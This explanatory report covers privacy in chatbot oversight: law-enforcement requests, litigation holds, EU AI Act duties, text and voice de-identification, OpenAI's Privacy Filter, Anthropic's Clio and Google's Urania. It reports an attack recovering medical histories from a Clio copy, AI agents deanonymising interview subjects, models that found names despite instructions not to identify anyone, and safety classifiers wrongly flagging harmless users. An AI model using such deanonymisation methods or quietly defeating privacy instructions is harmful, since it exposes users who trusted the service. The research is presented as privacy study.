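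Canada has gone furthest towards new rules since the shooting, though not as far as many accounts suggest. Bill C-34, as published at first reading, would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Providers would also have to disclose what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police and how many notifications they make, but the chapter on chatbots would not require them to notify the police.

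Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal campaign group, attacks Bill C-34's chatbot rules in an article for the Epoch Times. He argues that a provider can't interrupt every dangerous conversation without monitoring all the lawful ones, and that penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue will push companies to send doubtful cases to the police. He is right that software would have to monitor every conversation. The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* reads the bill as imposing no duty to search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can't respond to a suicidal message that hasn't been detected. Detection doesn't require a human reader, however, because the program that answers the message can also recognise it.

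Neilson's second point is plausible as a guess about incentives. A company that expects another Tumbler Ridge will worry more about missing a necessary referral than about making an unnecessary one. But he reads the bill too broadly when he suggests that a "crisis intervention service" might include the police, since the bill would have the chatbot direct the user to the service without sending it the user's chat. Publishing the criteria and the number of notifications would also make excessive reporting easier to notice. Requiring companies to publish how many referrals turned out to be mistaken would be even more useful.

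The bill may still change. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reported that a House of Commons committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes the responsible minister defending the bill before the committee shortly before 5 December. British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked for a change to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable.

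### When the authorities ask

Police can also request data from the provider. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It received 224 requests for other data, such as account details, and disclosed data in response to 146. It also received ten emergency requests, which don't need a court's approval, and granted one. In the first half of 2026, requests for content rose to 146, requests for other data to 620 and emergency requests to 28.

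These are small numbers for a service of ChatGPT's size, and the single emergency disclosure suggests that the company refuses some requests. For such disclosures, OpenAI requires a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data are necessary to prevent it (OpenAI, 2025). Requests about users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland go to its Irish company, which operates under Irish law.

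A private lawsuit affected far more people. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, but not those of enterprise and education customers. The obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI kept the chats it had already preserved.

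Preserving a chat doesn't require anyone to read it, and OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data. In a separate dispute over disclosure, Judge Wang ordered the company in November 2025 to give the news publishers' lawyers a random sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 percent of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. It offered to search the sample itself and hand over only those.

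Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He distinguished the chats from secretly recorded telephone calls because users had voluntarily submitted their messages to OpenAI. He also considered de-identification and the court's confidentiality rules sufficient protection. The publishers had a fair reason to distrust a search run by their opponent. They couldn't use chats that OpenAI had already filtered to work out how often ChatGPT copied articles, because those chats wouldn't be a representative sample.

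Software will have to do most of the searching, because a lawyer spending one minute per chat and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 167 years to read all 20 million. But the lawyers can open any conversation in the sample, and the users had no way to refuse. A provider that promises never to show a chat to a grader may still have to give it to a stranger's lawyers, unless it no longer has the chat.

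### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 55 of the AI Act contains the main monitoring duties for the companies behind large chatbots. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

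The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds deadlines, such as ten days for a first report after a company learns that its model was involved in a death. The code also commits its signatories to monitor their models after release and suggests ways to do so, including user feedback, incident-reporting channels and privacy-preserving logging.

Articles 72 and 73 impose separate monitoring and reporting duties on the providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A general chatbot doesn't normally count as high-risk, and the deal EU lawmakers reached in May 2026 postpones the main high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

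None of these provisions requires a provider to have people routinely read users' chats. A provider can learn of an incident from a complaint, a newspaper or a lawsuit. But once it learns that a user died after weeks of conversation with its chatbot, it can hardly report on the incident without finding out what the chatbot wrote, so someone will probably have to read that user's chats. Because the duty comes from EU law, the provider could plausibly cite it as a legal obligation under the GDPR to justify that investigation. The same duty would be much harder to cite for reviewing a random sample of other users' conversations.

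## Removing identity before a person reads

A provider can try to hide whose conversation it is before a grader or an investigator reads it. Companies use "de-identified" for quite different treatments, so a user who finds the term in a privacy policy can't tell how much a reviewer will still see.

### Unlinking, masking and anonymising

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot, "I'm Claire Fabre, I teach the oboe in Lyon, I have twins, and I started lithium in March. Can I take ibuprofen?"

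The provider first cuts the link to Claire Fabre's account by removing the username or replacing it with a random code. A reviewer can still read her name, because she typed it. The provider can then mask the text, using software that finds identifiers and replaces them with placeholders. This removes "Claire Fabre" and perhaps "Lyon", but leaves the oboe, the twins and the lithium. True anonymisation requires that nobody, including the provider, can identify her by any means they are reasonably likely to use. The provider would therefore have to make the details about the oboe and the twins vaguer and give up its own ways of tracing the text. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI promise some form of unlinking from the account, and Anthropic and OpenAI also try to mask identifiers.

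Unlinking hides a chat's author better from the reviewer than from the provider. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested how well a company could match unlinked chats to users whose earlier chats it held. They took real conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats, and from SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents. A program converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, then looked for the most similar older conversation.

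The method correctly matched at least one chat for 50 to 75 percent of about 30 programmers and up to 10 percent of the WildChat users, while wrongly matching no more than 10 percent of people who had no earlier chats on file. Random guessing would have found at most 5 percent of the programmers and 1 percent of the WildChat users. Programmers are probably unusually easy to match because they return to the same project for weeks. But the method also matched some WildChat users, even though the typical WildChat conversation contained only 45 words from the user. Tools that scrubbed identifiers or changed the writing style barely reduced the success rate.

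### Why a voice is harder to disguise

Removing the account link does even less to hide who is speaking in a recording. *Beyond EER* (2026) points out that speech carries the speaker's sex, age and accent as well as the words. People who know the speaker may need only a few seconds to recognise them, as a couple did when VRT played them a clip of their son.

Software can alter a voice while keeping the words intelligible. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of such systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and all of them leaked some information about the speaker's identity. Against the best system, an attacker did little better than guessing. With the worst, the real speaker was among the attacker's top 50 candidates 45 percent of the time. *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification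 Systems* (Seo, Aulov and Phillips, 2025) reports that publicly available classifiers recovered traits such as age range, sex and dialect from the altered speech of all five systems tested.

Average re-identification risk can also hide the speakers who are badly exposed. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, examined nearly 5,000 speakers and found that most were either easy or hard to re-identify, with few in between. Which speakers were easy to re-identify changed with the attacker, the anonymising software and the amount of speech. A provider therefore can't identify the vulnerable speakers in advance and withhold only their recordings.

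Disguising a voice also undermines Google's argument for using reviewers who know the speaker's accent, because a disguise that removes the accent removes what they are supposed to judge. Showing reviewers only a transcript hides the voice completely, but then nobody can check the transcript against the recording.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

For text, the best-documented masking tool from a chatbot company is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released on 22 April 2026 with a detailed model card. Anyone can download it and run it on a laptop.

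Privacy Filter began as a language model that predicted the next token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI replaced its output layer so that it labels each token instead, using the text on both sides. The model scores each token for 33 labels. One label is for tokens that are not part of an identifier. The other 32 combine eight categories of identifier with four positions: the beginning, inside or end of an identifier, or a whole identifier in one token. In "Ben Morgan", "Ben" should get the label for the beginning of a private person's name and "Morgan" the label for the end of one. A final step chooses the best-scoring sequence of labels that is consistent, so an identifier can't end without having begun. Users can adjust this step to mask more or less.

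The eight categories are private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None of them covers details about a person's illness, work or family.

The detector's recall is the share of real identifiers that it catches, and its precision is the share of its catches that are real identifiers. On a large synthetic benchmark, OpenAI measured a recall of 98.0 percent and a precision of 94.0 percent, counted by token. Labeling identifiers that the benchmark's makers had missed raised precision to 96.8 percent and hardly changed recall.

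Recall fell to 79.5 percent and precision to 41.4 percent on a dataset of medical consultations and legal questions, which are closer to what worries chatbot users. The scores fell partly because the dataset contains unusual account numbers and counts only details about the person asking. When OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, recall rose to 96.0 percent.

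Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently tested the released version of the filter on 32 benchmarks. Recall was between 70 and 85 percent on most of the sets with labelled personal information, but only 49 percent on English financial documents. The filter handled email addresses and phone numbers well and people's names worst. Names are a common weakness among detectors. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that several kinds missed about 20 to 40 percent of names that could also be something else, such as an organisation or a mineral.

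Some apparent misses are disagreements about labels. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a benchmark that counts "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that doesn't mention a passport. A filter that doesn't flag it loses recall, although a human reader might not be able to tell what it is.

Results in other languages depend heavily on the test. OpenAI measured a recall of 96 percent in English and roughly 72 to 82 percent in eleven other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, on simple sentences that announced the identifier just before giving it. Uppala found that the filter failed almost completely on names in Persian and Ukrainian. That test used general text rather than private messages, and the filter also did poorly in English, perhaps because it is meant to ignore public figures. But it did about ten times better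 in English than in Persian or Ukrainian, a difference that the type of text can't explain.

The filter also relies on clues in the surrounding text. It caught 89 percent of private dates when an explanation came before the date, 50 percent when it came afterwards and 22 percent when there was none. In another test, a user announced that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number much later. The filter missed the number more often as the gap grew. People often refer back like this in long chats, though usually without a code word.

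OpenAI also tested identifiers in awkward formats. Recall was 63 percent when extra spaces broke one up and 67 percent when the user wrote digits as words, but 98 percent for addresses that used "dot" in place of the punctuation mark. OpenAI calls these tests adversarial, but a transcript of someone reading out a phone number can easily contain digits as words.

In its announcement, OpenAI says that it uses "a fine-tuned version" of the model in its own privacy-preserving workflows, which it doesn't name. The model card mentions an internal version that distinguishes private information, such as a home address, from public information, such as an official state residence. The published scores are for the released model. The internal one may do better on real chats, but outsiders can't check.

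### How many chats still expose something

Even a high recall leaves many conversations incompletely masked, because a long chat gives the filter many chances to fail. If it catches each identifier with probability r, the chance that it catches all k identifiers in a chat is

P = rᵏ

With recall r = 0.97 and k = 10 identifiers in a chat, the probability P of removing all of them is about 74 percent, so roughly a quarter of such chats still expose at least one identifier. The table uses measured recall instead of the assumed 0.97.

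| Recall | Where the figure comes from | Chats with 3 identifiers that expose at least one | Chats with 10 identifiers that expose at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | OpenAI, synthetic benchmark | 6% | 18% |
| 97% | Assumed | 9% | 26% |
| 96% | OpenAI, medical and legal text after extra training | 12% | 34% |
| 79.5% | OpenAI, medical and legal text without it | 50% | 90% |
| 49% | Uppala, English financial text | 88% | Over 99% |

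If a filter catches 98 percent of identifiers, a grader who reads 40 chats a day, each with ten identifiers, would see about seven chats a day with at least one identifier left unmasked.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, which is unlikely. A filter that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears, and one that performs poorly on Ukrainian will do so throughout a Ukrainian chat. Fewer chats would then contain misses than the table suggests, but each of those chats would expose more. OpenAI's recall figures also only approximate r, because they count tokens. Masking "Morgan" but leaving "Ben" counts as half a success by that measure, but as a complete miss by Uppala's stricter count.

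### Identifying people from what remains

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, ran a commercial identifier detector on 5,000 real English conversations from WildChat, taking no more than one from each internet address. It found identifiers in more than 70 percent of them, even though WildChat's creators had already removed the ones they could find. Many of the detected identifiers were names in stories, which may be fictional, or names of organisations. The detector also found identifiers where users might not think of them, including in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of requests to edit code. For example, someone who asks for a translation of a landlord's letter pastes in the landlord's name as well as their own.

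Almost 15 percent of the WildChat conversations mentioned a sensitive subject that an identifier detector isn't designed to find, such as drug use or sexual preferences. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people with something to hide, so the rate may be lower among ordinary ChatGPT users.

Removing what people say about themselves doesn't stop others from guessing those details. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, religion or similar details, then had a language model infer some of these details from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Its mistakes followed stereotypes.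 It misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical questions with men, and it got the age group wrong for every user aged 45 or over. A human reviewer may make the same kind of guess, and a wrong guess can affect how they judge the conversation.

Naming the person is harder than guessing their gender, but language models that can search the web have made it cheap. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and matched six to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. At least one of the publications was a thesis, which has a single author, so that match pointed to one person. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed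 to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News from summaries of their posts, with names, handles and links removed. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the results. The agent identified 226 of them (67 percent), and 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers acknowledge that people who advertise their LinkedIn page are easier to find than people who hide, so the 67 percent success rate doesn't apply to everyone.

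The most direct test of masking is Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026). They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could name those people. The five best combinations named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of cases. Wen and Li then took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person and masked them with Presidio, a standard tool from Microsoft. The average success rate fell only from 75 to 62 percent, and at least one model still identified the person in 85 percent of the interviews. Presidio changed 0.42 percent of the characters. The models mostly relied on ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time.

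These people all had public web pages, so the success rates are far too high to apply to chatbot users in general. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. A short chat about a recipe should be even harder to match to a person. But the memory summary that OpenAI's contractors see makes a chat more like an interview.

A contractor who pasted a chat into another company's model to find out who wrote it would presumably be breaking their contract. But a grader who uses an AI search tool to check a chatbot's facts could also identify the user by accident. Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, and in 37 percent of the cases where a model then withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

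### What masking takes from the reviewer

Stronger masking helps protect speakers' identities, but it removes useful information. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared several anonymization methods on 53 of Anthropic's interviews whose speakers an AI agent had identified. They used three models to try to re-identify the speakers from each treated version. They also measured how much a researcher could still learn by connecting facts about the speaker with what the speaker said.

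| Treatment | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One simple request to a language model to anonymise the text | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Targeted rewriting | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Strictest differentially private rewriting | 0 | 0% |

In the targeted method, an agent with web search lists the details that might identify the speaker. A language model then replaces each passage that reveals them with something vaguer. Differential privacy is the only method in the table with a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical limit on how much the new text can reveal about the original words. At its strictest setting, it left nothing a researcher could use.

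Losing a quarter of the content may be acceptable in a study of how people use AI at work, but a grader may need the part that was removed. If the software replaces Claire's lithium with "a medication", the grader can't tell whether the chatbot should have warned her about ibuprofen. If it substitutes a different drug, a correct warning may look like a mistake.

A simpler problem is that crude placeholders can make people indistinguishable. In the sample email that OpenAI published with Privacy Filter, the sender and the recipient get the same placeholder. If a chat about a quarrel between a husband and a sister were masked this way, a grader couldn't tell who had said what. The scrubbing tool that Pham and colleagues tested avoids this by numbering the people. The sample email also masks a product's launch date, which identifies nobody but which a grader would need to check a reply about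 the schedule. Uppala found precision between 31 and 54 percent on most of the datasets with labelled personal information, which suggests that such mistakes are common.

In a safety review, identifying details may be the evidence. "I'll be outside Anna's office on Friday" names a person, a place and a time, which help a reviewer distinguish a plan from an angry remark. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is designed to remove at least some of these details. OpenAI warns that excessive redaction can remove context needed for review, and recommends that people be able to check the results in sensitive fields. Masking therefore suits improvement review much better than safety review, although even a safety reviewer rarely needs a bank account number.

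### Synthetic rewrites

A provider could have a model write a new conversation that poses the same problem with an invented person, instead of redacting details. Claire might become a violinist in Nantes with one son, still taking lithium. The grader would see a natural chat without gaps.

Rewriting a record doesn't always remove the details that identify a person. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) describes an audit of rewrites by a model explicitly told to leave out personal information. Many of the rewritten datasets contained few or no leaks. But in one collection of postings, the auditors found 121 matches with identifying details in real records. Of these, 116 were with records the model had rewritten, and five were with a comparison set it had not been given. If those five show how many matches to expect by chance, nearly all of the 116 were leaks.

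The evidence that rewriting preserves meaning is encouraging but indirect. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) found that rewritten clinical records balanced privacy and usefulness for model training fairly well. Summarising each record before rewriting it generally made the result no more useful, and sometimes less. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) reports a score of 0.92 out of 1 for similarity of meaning on restaurant and shop reviews, but such a score can stay high even when a rewrite changes the name of a drug. In a study by Li and colleagues, people compared passages with their targeted rewrites and judged 87 percent of the rewrites faithful.

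None of these studies tested whether a grader would give a rewritten chat the same mark as the original. A provider could find out by having volunteers' chats graded in both forms.

Chatbot conversations also pose a problem that clinical records don't, because the grader has to judge the chatbot's answer. If the rewriting model changes that answer, the grader may be marking its work instead of the chatbot's. The provider can avoid this by giving the rewritten question to the chatbot and grading the new reply. That would show whether the current version answers the question about lithium and ibuprofen correctly, but it might miss a failure that depended on the user's spelling, dialect or muddled wording. It also can't show what the chatbot told the real Claire, which an investigator would need to know if she had come to harm.

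## Fewer readers: machine summaries, sealed processing and access controls

A provider can learn a good deal about its users' conversations without giving them to graders. In aggregate analysis, software processes the conversations and people see only summaries of groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presented the first detailed design of such a system for chatbot conversations. Anthropic had run the system on a million conversations with Claude.

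### How Clio summarises conversations

Suppose Claire Fabre's question about lithium and ibuprofen is one of them. A language model first answers a set question about her chat, such as what she wanted the chatbot to do, and leaves out private details. It might write "asks whether a painkiller is safe with a psychiatric drug". Another program converts that sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A standard clustering method then groups sentences with similar numbers, which puts Claire's question with others about combining medicines.

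Clio then discards every group that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. The limit on accounts is needed because one person can fill a group by asking the same question many times. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the conversation summaries and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. A final model removes any group whose description still reveals something private. Staff see the titles, descriptions and counts, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

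The team treated names as private, along with any description that could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on known subjects in several languages. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49, while a person who spent a minute on each would need nearly 1,700 hours.

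Clio's privacy depends largely on models following instructions, which is hard to guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on the researchers' own copy of the system that recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the artificial medical chats it targeted.

Anthropic also uses Clio for safety, with some of the privacy protections removed. In this mode, Clio keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final privacy check and can trace results to individual accounts, although only a few authorised staff can see the results. Anthropic used it this way to find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to generate keywords for search-engine spam. None of the network's conversations broke the rules on its own, so a reviewer reading chats one at a time would probably have missed them all.

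Tamkin and colleagues also compared Clio's results with those of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Correcting false alarms like these spares harmless users from having a safety reviewer open their chats. But Clio did not replace the reviewers, who still read some conversations before Anthropic closed any accounts.

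### Labels that are hard to check

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had run their own studies using Clio (now called Anthropic Insights). Each team analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations without seeing any of them. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

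Findings like this depend on how a model interprets the researchers' questions. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and the researchers may never notice because nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the labels against the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories for Claude's users.

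Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected such an error. When staff checked Clio by hand for the original paper, about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. The descriptions also tend to be exaggerated, and ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If the model is asked what the chatbot did wrong, its answer will include a fault even when the conversation has none.

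Clio's accuracy figures cover only the subjects of conversations. The original paper did not validate Clio on questions about the chatbot's behaviour or the user's feelings. This seriously limits Clio as a replacement for graders, whose main job is to judge whether the chatbot answered well.

Rare events are even harder to measure by machine. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations in which about 0.002 percent, or one in 50,000, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. A program that wrongly flagged one in 50,000 harmless conversations could produce that figure even if no request had broken the rules. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations to find out whether that had happened.

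OpenAI took a simpler approach in 2025, when it worked with university economists to study about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Software removed identifying details and sorted the messages into categories, and no member of the research team saw what users had written, according to a Harvard summary. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* notes that when the team combined data in a protected environment, it could obtain only aggregate results for groups of at least 100 users. Sorting messages into set categories makes months easy to compare, but it can't reveal uses nobody anticipated, whereas Clio's grouping sometimes can.

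A company can also learn about an individual without anyone reading the conversation. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI ran classifiers on conversations without human review, then used account identifiers to link the results to users' survey answers. If a classifier's result suggests that a particular account holder is severely distressed, it may be health data even though nobody has read the chat.

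### Differential privacy and its cost

Clio's minimum group sizes make it unlikely that a description reveals one person's chat, but they don't say how unlikely. Differential privacy sets a limit by adding random noise to the analysis. An analysis M meets the standard if, for any two sets of data x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and for any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

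Here Pr means probability, and δ is a small allowance for failure, which can be zero. ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, including Claire's chat can make a result at most about 4 percent more likely. If ε is 1, it can make the result up to about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

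*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to summaries of chatbot conversations at Google. It groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when choosing the centres of the groups and again when counting their members. A model then chooses up to five words for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the word counts, and another model writes the description from the most frequent words alone. That model never sees the conversations, so it cannot repeat private sentences from them.

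Urania's summaries lost a great deal of detail. Liu and colleagues found that they covered 72 percent of the topics identified by a version without formal privacy when Urania was at its loosest setting, but only 8 percent at its strictest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the version without formal privacy filed the conversation under Russian language support, and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

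Even these settings gave weak formal guarantees. The privacy budgets for all the steps add up to an ε of about 17 at the loosest setting and 5 at the strictest. Leaving δ aside, one conversation could make a result up to 24 million times as likely at the loosest setting, or 148 times at the strictest. These are worst cases, and the real leakage may be far smaller. In a small test with ε at 21, a simple detector could hardly tell whether a sensitive chat was in the data. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.58 for the version without formal privacy.

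When a language model compared the two kinds of summary, it chose Urania's as better in 62 to 70 percent of cases. But both kinds scored poorly when a model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

More data makes the trade-off between privacy and accuracy much easier. If an analysis uses its whole privacy budget, ε, on a single count, the noise typically changes that count by about 1/ε. When ε is 0.04, that is about 25 conversations, which hardly matters in a group of 10,000 but could hide a fault that affected 20 people.

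Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They did not look at any user's prompt or image, and they kept ε at or below 0.04. They could still identify fairly specific trends, such as pictures of people in Brazil jerseys, but the noise kept them from precisely comparing how people worded different kinds of request.

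This guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a person has written. If someone had 50 conversations in the data, the limit for all of them together would be e^(50 × 0.04), or about 7.4, instead of 1.04. Protection is therefore weakest for regular users, who have probably revealed the most.

Most of these systems also count each characteristic separately, according to *SHIP* (2026), a later design that uses Urania for comparison. An analyst might learn how many chats concern medication and how many are in Persian, but not how many are both. It would be hard to discover from separate counts that a chatbot gives poor medical advice only in Persian.

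### Processing that the operator cannot read

After an aggregate analysis, the provider still has the original chats and could let people read them under a different policy. Confidential computing is meant to remove that ability. The user's phone encrypts a request so that only protected hardware in the data centre can decrypt it, and the server's administrators cannot see the request while the software processes it.

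Before sending anything, the phone requests a signed fingerprint of the server's software from the server's hardware, a check called attestation. If the company had replaced that software with a version that secretly copied chats, the fingerprint would not match an approved one, and the phone would not send the request.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that its devices send to servers. Christakis writes that Apple uses the data only to answer the request, cannot access it and does not keep it afterwards. Meta introduced Private Processing in 2025, which lets WhatsApp users apply AI features to their messages. It runs on protected AMD and NVIDIA hardware, and its stated aim is to prevent Meta and WhatsApp from reading the messages. Google describes a similar system, Private AI Compute, in which administrators have no access to the running software.

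Outsiders can verify more about sealed processing than they can about a privacy policy. Apple lets independent researchers inspect the whole software stack of Private Cloud Compute, so they can check whether it stores requests. Attestation then shows that the servers are running that software, but not that the software is free of mistakes or that the hardware has no undiscovered flaws. Users also have to trust the app that performs the check, and that app usually comes from the same company.

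These systems make abuse harder to investigate. The model can still refuse a request, a classifier inside the protected hardware can end a conversation, and a user can report a bad answer by sending the company a copy. But if the classifier mistakes a novelist's questions about murder for a real plan, no employee can read the chat and correct the error. The company would also struggle to find a spam network like the one Clio uncovered, because it couldn't compare conversations across accounts. If a user died after weeks of conversation with the chatbot, investigators would depend on any copy left on the user's device.

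Some of this knowledge can leave the hardware in aggregate form. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that combines sealed hardware with private statistics. A language model interprets the data inside the hardware, and differential privacy protects the totals that come out (Tandon, 2026, *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*). A developer could learn that many transcripts of medical appointments seem incomplete without seeing any of them. That may be enough to locate the problem, and the developer could then try to reproduce it with recordings from volunteers.

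Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announced a system for businesses that want to keep their data from the provider. It checks for misuse while storing the data in a cloud the customer controls. Anthropic argues that it can't easily detect stolen login details without monitoring how people use them. The system protects a company's secrets from Anthropic, but the employer may still be able to read employees' chats.

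### Sealed Mode for health conversations

Christakis proposes that chatbots offer a separate "Sealed Mode", starting with health. Claire would choose it from the menu before asking about lithium. The provider would not train on the conversation, use it for advertising or include it in random samples for graders, and would soon delete the text. People could read the conversation only in exceptional cases that met written criteria.

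Unlike the temporary chats that providers already offer, which the chatbot can't draw on later, Sealed Mode could keep a health profile with Claire's permission. The profile would list her conditions, medicines and allergies, so the chatbot would have a record of the lithium next time. It would stay inside Sealed Mode, and she could view or delete it at any time.

One objection to Sealed Mode is that people planning something harmful would use it to avoid detection. Christakis offers two answers. Sealed Mode could be limited to health topics, so that nobody could use it to plan a fraud. Software could also still check for a few serious dangers, such as an imminent threat of suicide, and pass those conversations to a person.

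The limit on subjects would keep out most fraudsters and spammers, but it works poorly when the danger is itself medical. A poisoner and a worried parent may both ask how much of a drug is fatal, and both questions are within a health service's scope. Sealed Mode would therefore depend heavily on automatic checks in the conversations where software has the most trouble judging a person's intent.

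Christakis also suggests confidential computing for Sealed Mode, but this is hard to combine with human review. Staff can intervene in an emergency only if the provider has some way into the sealed system, which it could misuse. The sealed software could possibly release a single conversation when that conversation meets a published condition, as a compromise. Outsiders could then inspect the condition, although publishing it in detail would also help people avoid triggering it.

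Apple's and WhatsApp's systems are weaker evidence that Sealed Mode is feasible than Christakis implies, because they avoid keeping data between requests, while a health profile has to last for months. The provider could store the profile encrypted and leave the key on Claire's phone, but if she lost the phone, she might lose the profile too. Christakis leaves the architecture to the providers and acknowledges that stronger protection may raise costs, slow the service or limit its features.

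A greater doubt is whether the provider could maintain the quality of the answers, because graders would no longer see random samples of the conversations in which a mistake could do the most harm. If the chatbot started giving wrong advice about lithium, the provider might find out only from complaints or from tests with invented patients. In Sealed Mode, the provider could reduce this problem by asking Claire, after a poor answer, whether a pharmacist may read that exchange.

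Sealed Mode would also protect only people who chose it before they disclosed anything sensitive. Someone may ask an ordinary chatbot for a train timetable and mention an hour later that the journey is to a cancer clinic. The chatbot could then offer to switch to Sealed Mode, but the provider would also have to seal what the user had already typed.

Christakis sets out several ways to check that a provider keeps its promises, including a declaration by the provider, a technical standard, and a certificate under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR. A declaration would be quickest but would give users little more assurance than a privacy policy. Certification would be more convincing, though certifiers would have to keep up with software that changes every few weeks.

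### Controls on the remaining readers

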